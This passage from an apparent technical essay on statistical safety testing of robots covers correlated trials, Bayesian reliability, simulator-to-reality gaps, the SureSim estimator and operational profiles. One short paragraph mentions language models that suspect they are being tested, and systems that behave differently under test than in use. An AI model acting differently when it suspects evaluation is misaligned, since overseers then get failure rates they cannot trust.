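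Bowyer and colleagues compared such a model with clustered standard errors on simulated language model tests. Their example is a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, so a hard passage lowers the score on all its questions. They again drew overall success rates θ evenly from 0 to 1, and added a number d that controls how similar the passages are. They then drew each passage's success rate from a beta distribution with parameters dθ and d(1 − θ). The correlation between results on two questions about the same passage is 1/(d + 1).

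With little data, the clustered normal intervals contained the true rate less often than they should have, though they were designed for this problem. Clopper-Pearson and Wilson intervals, which ignore the passages, did not have the right coverage either. Only the Bayesian version of the random-effects model had the right coverage at every sample size, from 3 to 100 questions.

The experiment favours the Bayesian method, because its priors for θ and d were the same distributions that generated the data. It also uses very strong correlations. In half of the simulated tests ρ was above 0.59, so even 100 questions could contain little independent information. The clustered interval's failure in small samples is still believable, since the interval combines a normal approximation with a variance estimated from a few groups. The Bayesian method is also weak when a safety test has hardly any failures,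 because the data then contain little information about the spread between rooms and the prior for d largely determines the bound.

### When the normal approximation still works

We can apply the central limit theorem to room totals instead of individual runs. The normal approximation works if there are many independent rooms and no single room dominates the total. It is then useful to count the rooms with failures. In the example, the 400 failures come from only 20 rooms, so they support the approximation much less than 400 independent failures would. When failures are strongly concentrated in bad rooms, the approximation needs roughly 100 rooms with failures, rather than the earlier minimum of about 100 failures.

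Dividing the runs unequally among rooms reduces the effective sample size further. Suppose the maker does 5,050 of the 10,000 runs in its own laboratory and 50 in each of 99 other rooms. With ρ = 0.05, the effective sample size drops from 1,681 to 77. Nearly all of the variance now comes from one laboratory, so the distribution of the average may not be close to normal.

The rooms must also be independent of each other, which is doubtful if one robot visits them all. Suppose a shared camera fault creates a correlation of only 0.001 between every pair of runs, and there is no other dependence. The variance inflation for 10,000 runs is then about 11 and the effective sample size about 910. More runs with that robot cannot raise the effective sample size above 1,000. Clustering by room would miss this correlation, because a fault present in every room creates no differences between rooms. The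 maker has to test several robots to measure it.

### Doubt about independence after a clean test

A test without failures cannot show how strongly failures cluster. The assessor can only express a prior doubt about independence and calculate its consequences. Salako and Zhao do this with a simple model in which x is the failure probability of a run and λ is the probability that a failure follows a failure. The probability of n safe runs in a row is

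(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]^(n − 1)

If λ = x, the runs are independent and the expression reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ = 1, the first outcome repeats forever, and the probability is 1 − x however long the test is. With λ = 0.9, a robot at the city's limit of 0.1% has a 37% chance of completing 10,000 runs without a failure, compared with 0.0045% under independence. Its failures come in bursts of ten on average, so the test can easily fall between bursts.

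Choosing a full prior for x and λ would be difficult, so Salako and Zhao use conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method calculates the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with them would give. In one example, the developers' target is a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, and the system completes 100,000 tests without a failure. Assuming independence, the assessor can be 99% confident that the failure probability is below 4.7 in 100,000. If the assessor instead gives a 0.35% prior probability to the runs being positively correlated, the bound rises to 1 in 10, about 2,100 times higher.

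The jump is so large because more safe runs don't count against perfect dependence, but they reduce the probability of every explanation in which the runs are independent and can fail, even those in which the chance of failure is low. A small initial doubt about independence can therefore grow until it reaches the 1% chance of error that the confidence level allows.

For the same reason, confidence can fall as safe runs accumulate. A companion paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), describes three assessors of a nuclear protection system. The assessors were initially 60%, 63% and 83% confident that the failure probability was at most 1 in 10,000, and each gave positive correlation a 5% chance. Their worst-case confidence at first stayed close to the value under independence, then peaked and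 declined towards zero. Salako and Muhammad found the same rise and fall for a self-driving car's safety monitor, and assuming independence gave the most optimistic result.

This conclusion depends partly on the worst case, which assigns perfect dependence only to unsafe systems. If the assessor considered perfect dependence equally possible for safe systems, confidence would no longer fall to zero after a long clean record. Confidence also keeps rising if the system might have no faults, but only up to a limit. With a 70% prior probability of no faults and a 1% probability of positive correlation, that limit is about 98.6%.

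A few isolated failures can help, because safe runs after a failure show that the outcomes are not perfectly dependent. Confidence can then eventually approach certainty, though only after many more runs. A maker does not have to wait for failures and can instead test several robots in randomly chosen rooms, which gives direct evidence that no single hidden condition decided every outcome.

### Measured correlation in robot tests

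Robot studies rarely report the correlation between runs. The experiment by Gläßer and colleagues is one of the few that allow a rough estimate. They tested two robots, a Spot and a Stretch 3, in different laboratories on randomly configured IKEA shelves. The robots made 568 attempts to open doors or drawers, and each robot faced six to eight shelf configurations per task.

Spot's success rate with drawers ranged from 65% to 100%, depending on the subset of shelves. Spot did better than Stretch overall, at 88% against 64%, but its 65% on one subset was lower than Stretch's 71% on another.

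Gläßer and colleagues calculated that the smallest difference between the robots that the study could reliably detect was 33 percentage points for doors and 23 for drawers. These figures imply standard errors about twice as large as independent attempts would give, and so variances about four times as large. That corresponds to a correlation between attempts on the same shelf of roughly 0.26 for doors and 0.15 for drawers, which is three to five times the 0.05 in the example with 100 rooms. Both correlations are very uncertain because there were so few shelves, and they may not apply to a delivery robot that fails much less often.

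Halving the detectable difference would take about four times as many shelves, according to Gläßer and colleagues. One experimenter needed three days for about 150 attempts with Spot, so the cost of a new configuration matters. If setting up a room costs as much as c runs, the standard error for a given budget is smallest with about √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ) runs per room. For c = 100 and a correlation ρ of 0.05, that is 44 runs. For the price of the original test, the maker could use about 139 rooms, and the effective sample size would rise from 1,681 to about 1,940 with 39% fewer runs. At a correlation of 0.2, the best number falls to 20.

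## Why test scenarios may not share one distribution with real use

Even independent runs can mislead the maker, because the i.i.d. assumption also requires them to come from one distribution. The usual standard error is still safe to use if the scenarios in a test merely differ in difficulty. But if the whole test represents different conditions from those the robot will meet, the maker gets a precise estimate of the robot's performance under the test conditions rather than in real use.

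### Scenarios of unequal difficulty

Suppose the maker tests the robot on a fixed list of n scenarios, some easy and some hard. In scenario i the robot fails with probability pᵢ, whatever happens in the other runs. Writing p̄ for the average of these probabilities, the number of failures has variance

Var(k) = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = np̄(1 − p̄) − Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²

The first term on the right is the binomial variance, and the second can only reduce it. Unequal difficulty therefore never makes the binomial standard error too small.

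For example, suppose 1,000 of 10,000 scenarios are icy, each with a 31% probability of failure, and the rest are dry, each with a 1% probability. The average failure probability is 4%. The true standard error is 0.17 percentage points, while the binomial formula gives 0.20. The formula's result is too high because it includes chance variation in the number of icy scenarios, which the list fixes at 1,000.

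The exact bounds also hold. The probability of seeing no failures is the product of all the (1 − pᵢ). A product of numbers with a given average is largest when they are all equal, so this probability is at most (1 − p̄)ⁿ, and the zero-failure bound remains valid for p̄. Hoeffding proved in 1956 that unequal difficulty cannot make a count of c or fewer failures more likely if c is at least one below the expected count. For rare failures, Clopper-Pearson therefore gives a valid upper bound on p̄.

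All this assumes the difficulties are fixed in advance. If chance decides whether a hundred runs all take place on a glossy floor, the runs are correlated and the variance grows.

The bound also applies only to p̄, the average failure probability over the runs in the test. Suppose the robot's wheels wear down during 10,000 runs, so that its failure probability rises steadily from 0.02% to 0.06%. The average is 0.04%, but by the end of the test the robot fails in 0.06% of trips. If the wear continues at the same pace, the robot will reach the city's limit of 0.1% after another 10,000 trips.

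### Where the mismatch comes from

Simulators are one source of mismatch. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* lists differences in lighting and object textures, inaccurate contact physics, and wrong values for properties such as friction. Robot policies can be sensitive to all of these. The delivery robot might cross a wet kerb safely in a simulator that leaves out the glare on its camera, then misjudge the same kerb outdoors.

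Physical tests avoid these errors, but they take place at a particular time and place. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that stays in one city all year. The roads and the software don't change, but rain, darkness, glare and heavy traffic become more or less frequent with the seasons. They therefore model each season as a distribution over scenarios, since two seasons might have the same list of possible scenarios.

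He and colleagues distinguish naturalistic environmental variables from adversarial ones. The weather is naturalistic because it doesn't depend on the robot's weaknesses and the maker can estimate how often it rains. A teenager who discovers that waving an umbrella stops the robot, and keeps doing it, is closer to an adversary. Past frequencies are a poor guide to such behaviour because the teenager repeats whatever works. In the supplement to the current version, the error from the environment model comes from estimating the naturalistic variables. A maker who also expects deliberate interference could assume the worst case for it and sample only the naturalistic variables.

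Salako and Muhammad make a single distribution more plausible by restricting the data to an "operational slice", such as dry daytime city driving at signalised junctions, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with one software version. Even within a slice, they consider the i.i.d. assumption "only approximate, at best". The results also apply only to that slice, so a clean record on dry days is no evidence about driving in rain.

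### Software updates

If the software version is part of the slice, each update leaves the maker with a new slice that contains no data. He et al. would repeat the proof after each update, but they know of no effective solution that anyone has put into practice.

With enough computers, a maker can finish simulated tests between software updates. At a threshold of 5 in 10 million, a failure-free test takes one computer 69 days, so a maker who updates the software every week would need about ten computers. But an update can also change how much the simulated robot's behaviour differs from the real robot's, and measuring that difference again requires new physical trials.

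He and colleagues are less worried about changes in the environment. They expect most of its variables to stay stable for long periods, so they would fine-tune the environment model on new data only occasionally. That expectation seems reasonable for street layouts, but less so for ice or the habits of pedestrians still getting used to robots.

### People who react to the machine

The robot's behaviour affects which scenarios occur. Suppose cyclists cut in front of the robot on 1% of its trips, and it fails on 4% of those trips and on no others. Its failure rate is 0.04%. An update then makes the robot wait longer at kerbs, and impatient cyclists start cutting in on 3% of trips. The robot handles each situation as well as before, but its failure rate has tripled to 0.12%, above the city's limit. A simulator that replays recorded cyclists would still give 0.04%, because the recorded cyclists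 don't react to the longer wait.

The same feedback makes it hard to judge outcomes in real traffic. Salako and Muhammad studied a safety monitor for a self-driving car. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, that doesn't show that braking was necessary. Judging the decision requires reconstructing what would have happened without it, including how other road users might have responded. Salako and Muhammad describe earlier studies that did this with simulation, but warn that the answer depends on the model and may not be definitive. Street tests with a human minder have the same difficulty, since the record won't contain the failures that the minder prevented.

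The tested system may also recognise the test. Language models sometimes write that they suspect they are being tested. This evidence doesn't directly concern robots, but any system that behaves differently when it suspects a test has a different failure rate in testing than in use.

### More scenarios do not close the gap

Suppose the robot fails in 0.05% of simulated trips and 0.12% of real ones. The maker tests it only in simulation and calculates the Clopper-Pearson upper bound at 95% confidence. The city admits the robot if the bound is below 0.1%.

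| Simulated scenarios | Chance that the city admits the robot | Chance that the bound covers the real failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 44% | 24% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | almost 0% |

In a small test, the upper bound is high enough to cover the real failure rate on the city's streets, even if the test records no failures. As the sample grows, the bound approaches the simulated failure rate of 0.05% and almost certainly falls below the real rate. It still covers the simulated rate at least 95% of the time, so the extra scenarios make the maker more confident in a rate that doesn't apply to the streets.

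### How large the gap can be

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of scenarios. Since a scenario includes everything that happens during a run, the failed scenarios form such a set. Writing TV for the distance between the simulated and the real distribution,

|p_real − p| ≤ TV

No smaller limit is possible without knowing more about which scenarios fail, because the failures might be exactly the set of scenarios whose probability differs most between the distributions.

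For self-driving cars, He and colleagues cite a crash rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, treated here as a rate per scenario. Even if the simulated system never fails, this inequality alone can prove that the real crash rate is below that figure only if TV is below it too. The two distributions could then differ in at most one scenario in 2 million. In the example of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the TV between the two seasons is at least 0.05, which is at least 100,000 times too large.

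The maker also could not easily verify such close agreement. The simulator might lack a kind of scenario that occurs 5 times in 10 million trips, and the maker would need about 6 million recorded real trips to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The inequality's bound is usually much larger than the actual difference in failure rates, because most differences between simulation and reality don't affect failures. If ice occurs on 1% of simulated trips and 2% of real ones, the distance is at least 0.01, so the bound is at least 1 percentage point. But if a robot fails on 4% of icy trips and no others, its failure rate is only 0.04 points higher in reality.

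The supplement to the first version of the proposal by He and colleagues has a bound that takes the failures into account. Let g(x) be the real probability density of scenarios and h(x) the simulated one. The error from the environment model is then at most

max |g(x) − h(x)| × ∫ f(x) dx

The integral is the volume of the failure region, which is the part of the scenario space that ends in failure, regardless of how often those scenarios occur. Replacing the difference between the densities with its largest value everywhere gives the bound.

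Suppose the scenarios differ only in a cyclist's speed, from 0 to 10 metres per second, and the probability densities of that speed in testing and in real use never differ by more than 0.02 per metre per second. If the robot fails only within a band of speeds 0.03 metres per second wide, the resulting error in the failure rate is at most 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.0006, or 0.06 percentage points. The total variation distance between the two distributions could be as large as 10 percentage points.

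To use this bound, the maker needs two numbers that a test doesn't supply. One is the largest difference between the densities, including in scenarios nobody has recorded. The other is the volume of the failure region, which the maker would know only after finding all the failures.

The bound also gets looser as the number of variables grows. Suppose ten independent variables each range from 0 to 1 and the simulator draws them evenly, so its density is 1 everywhere. If the real density of each variable peaks at 2, their joint density peaks at 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the largest difference between the real and simulated densities is 1,023. Even if the failure region fills only a millionth of the space, the bound is about 0.1 percentage points, which is the city's entire limit. The peak will often lie among the most ordinary scenarios, where the robot is safest. Once those scenarios are proven safe,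 the maximum is taken only over the rest, which is why He and colleagues argue that their split controls the error better.

In the current version, they suggest estimating the ratio of the two densities. This is a better match for rare failures. If no failing scenario is more than R times as probable in reality as in simulation, then

p_real ≤ R × p

With R = 2, the robot meets the city's limit if its simulated failure rate is at most 0.05%, which takes 5,990 failure-free scenarios to show at 95% confidence. But the simulator must be able to produce every kind of failure that occurs in reality. If it contains no dogs on leads, R is infinite for a robot that gets tangled in the leads. Estimating R also requires real examples of the rare scenarios in which the robot fails.

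### Joining a few real trials to many simulated ones

The maker can avoid modelling the gap by measuring it directly. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* introduces a method called SureSim, which runs the same situations in both worlds. The tester draws n + N real environments at random and tests the policy in a simulated copy of each one. The tester then picks n of them at random for physical trials as well, and calculates

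estimate = average simulated score over all n + N environments + average of (real score − simulated score) over the n pairs

The second average, called the rectifier, corrects the simulator's bias. If the simulator overstates the policy's score by 10 points on average, the rectifier subtracts about 10 points. The expected value of the estimate equals the real average score, however poor the simulator is. SureSim computes the interval with a betting method, which guarantees coverage at every sample size.

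The researchers tested two policies on a robot arm that picked up objects and put them on a plate or in a box. They had about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They took more than 2,000 additional simulated objects from a public repository. To make each simulation predict its real trial better, they used the same random seed in both and averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions.

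The first policy had learned only to pick up a tomato and was tested on other objects. The correlation between its real and simulated scores was 0.72. With 60 pairs of real and simulated trials and 700 additional simulations, SureSim's 90% interval had an average width of 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.187 for the 60 real trials alone. SureSim needed over 25% fewer real trials than real testing alone would have needed to produce an interval of the same width. For the second policy, a general-purpose model fine-tuned on seven objects, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction in real trials was over 20%.

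When the researchers limited the second policy to three easier starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and SureSim saved nothing. The method helps only if the difference between the real and simulated scores varies less than the real scores themselves. If both kinds of score have standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the variance of the difference is

2(1 − ρ)σ²

This is below σ² only when ρ is above one half. A constant bias does no harm because it doesn't add to the variance. The reduction in variance depends on how well the simulator predicts which situations will go badly.

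More simulations can't make up for too few pairs, because they don't reduce uncertainty about the rectifier. In one check, the researchers resampled their simulated objects to create up to 50,000 additional runs, but SureSim's interval had stopped narrowing by about 5,000.

Suppose the delivery robot fails on 1 in 1,000 real trips for a reason that the simulator leaves out. Every simulated trip will be failure-free, and n physical trips will all be failure-free with probability 0.999ⁿ. However many simulations the maker runs, it still needs about 3,000 failure-free physical trips to show with 95% confidence that the robot meets the city's limit. The 20–25% savings come from graded scores that vary considerably, and they do not carry over to a robot that almost never fails.

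SureSim still assumes that the environments are i.i.d. draws from the distribution of interest, but the experiments met this condition only approximately. The additional simulated objects came from a different collection than the real ones, and the researchers removed any that had no real counterpart in category or shape. If the remaining simulated objects were easier to grasp than the real ones, the rectifier wouldn't correct for the difference, because it compares simulated and real results only on the paired objects.

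To check the coverage, the researchers treated one simulator setting as reality and another, with different lighting, as the simulation. They also tried control variates, a method from self-driving research that adjusts the estimate according to the measured correlation. Its interval depends on an estimated variance, and its coverage could get worse as they added simulations. *Beyond Binary Success* later used the same paired estimator for robot manipulation, with simulated scenes reconstructed by 3D Gaussian splatting. It too draws the environments independently from one distribution.

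### Weighting failures by real use

Software engineers have long described the conditions of real use with an operational profile, a probability distribution over all the inputs a program may receive. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, apply it to classifiers, such as the part of a robot that recognises objects. They estimate the probability that the classifier mislabels a random input from real use, in four steps:

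1. Divide the space of inputs into cells small enough that every input in a cell should have the same label.
2. Estimate from operational data the probability wᵢ that an input falls in cell i.
3. Sample inputs within each cell to estimate the probability qᵢ that the classifier gets them wrong.
4. Add up the products wᵢqᵢ to obtain the overall probability of error.

In one example, the inputs are points in a square divided into 62,500 cells. The estimated error rate is 0.30% if every cell counts equally, and 0.49% if each cell is weighted by the operational profile, which describes how often inputs fall there in real use. Weighting alone raises the estimate by nearly two thirds because the classifier makes most of its mistakes near the middle of the square, where inputs are also most common.

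The method's last step is a normal approximation, which adds a multiple of the standard error to the estimate. The published numbers for this step are inconsistent. The example lists a variance of 0.000004, which means a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, so the 97.5% upper bound should be about 0.88%, but the published bound is 0.4899%. Either the column labelled as variance contains standard deviations, or the calculation left out the square root.

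The method makes strong assumptions: that successive inputs are independent, that the estimates for different cells are independent, and that the data represent real use. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that independence between cells is hard to justify in practice, and that the data often don't represent real use because developers tend to collect training data evenly across categories. Camera images create far too many cells to examine, so for a simulated underwater vehicle they compressed each image to eight numbers and sampled a limited set of small regions. In this version they ignore uncertainty in the profile, so an error in the weights doesn't widen the margin.

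If the data don't match real use, Dong and colleagues suggest reweighting them or generating more data with the help of expert knowledge. They also suggest updating the profile during operation, with a detector for sudden changes. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) proposes a simple update in which the system counts how often each category of input occurs and adds the new counts to the old ones. One self-driving car would update its profile slowly because it faces so many kinds of input, but a fleet can pool its counts.

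Simply adding new counts to old ones makes the profile slow to reflect a change of season, even with a fleet. Suppose the delivery robots recorded ice on 1% of 10,000 autumn trips, and winter raises the share to 3%. After 10,000 winter trips, the combined profile shows ice on 2% of trips. A change detector that discarded the autumn counts would bring the estimate to about 3%.

With the right profile, the maker can update the failure rate without new tests. If the robot still fails on 4% of icy trips and no others, and 3% of trips are icy, its overall failure rate is 0.12%. This assumes that the failure rate within each category stays the same. The rate would change if winter ice were thicker than the ice in the test, or if an update had changed how the robot brakes.

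### Reusing evidence after a change

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues look for a middle course between keeping all the old test results after a change and discarding them all. They use conservative Bayesian inference, which finds the lowest confidence in a claim that is consistent with a few stated beliefs. In their example, a self-driving car has driven in winter and must now be assessed for summer. The assessor is 80% confident, for each season, that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios. The assessor is also 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because difficult scenarios are less frequent in summer. The assessor wants to support the claim that the summer failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000.

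With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter evidence, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident in the claim. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to about 89.9%, so they replace an estimated 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less confidence, because it is relevant to summer only through the assessor's belief that summer is no worse than winter.

Most of the final confidence comes from the initial 80%, which the assessor has to justify separately. The 90% is also a judgement. A lower share of difficult scenarios, 9% instead of 14%, supports the 90% only if the remaining difficult scenarios are not more dangerous. For example, the delivery robot may meet less ice in summer but more children playing on the pavement. The argument also doesn't help a maker who tested in summer and wants to operate in winter, since few assessors would believe that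 winter is no worse. Within each season, the calculation still treats scenarios as independent, with one fixed failure rate.

The example changes only the season, and extending the framework to software updates remains future work. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) had already applied the same general approach to a new version of a self-driving car and to the same car in a new environment. The belief that an updated version is no worse needs its own evidence, because fixing one fault can introduce another.
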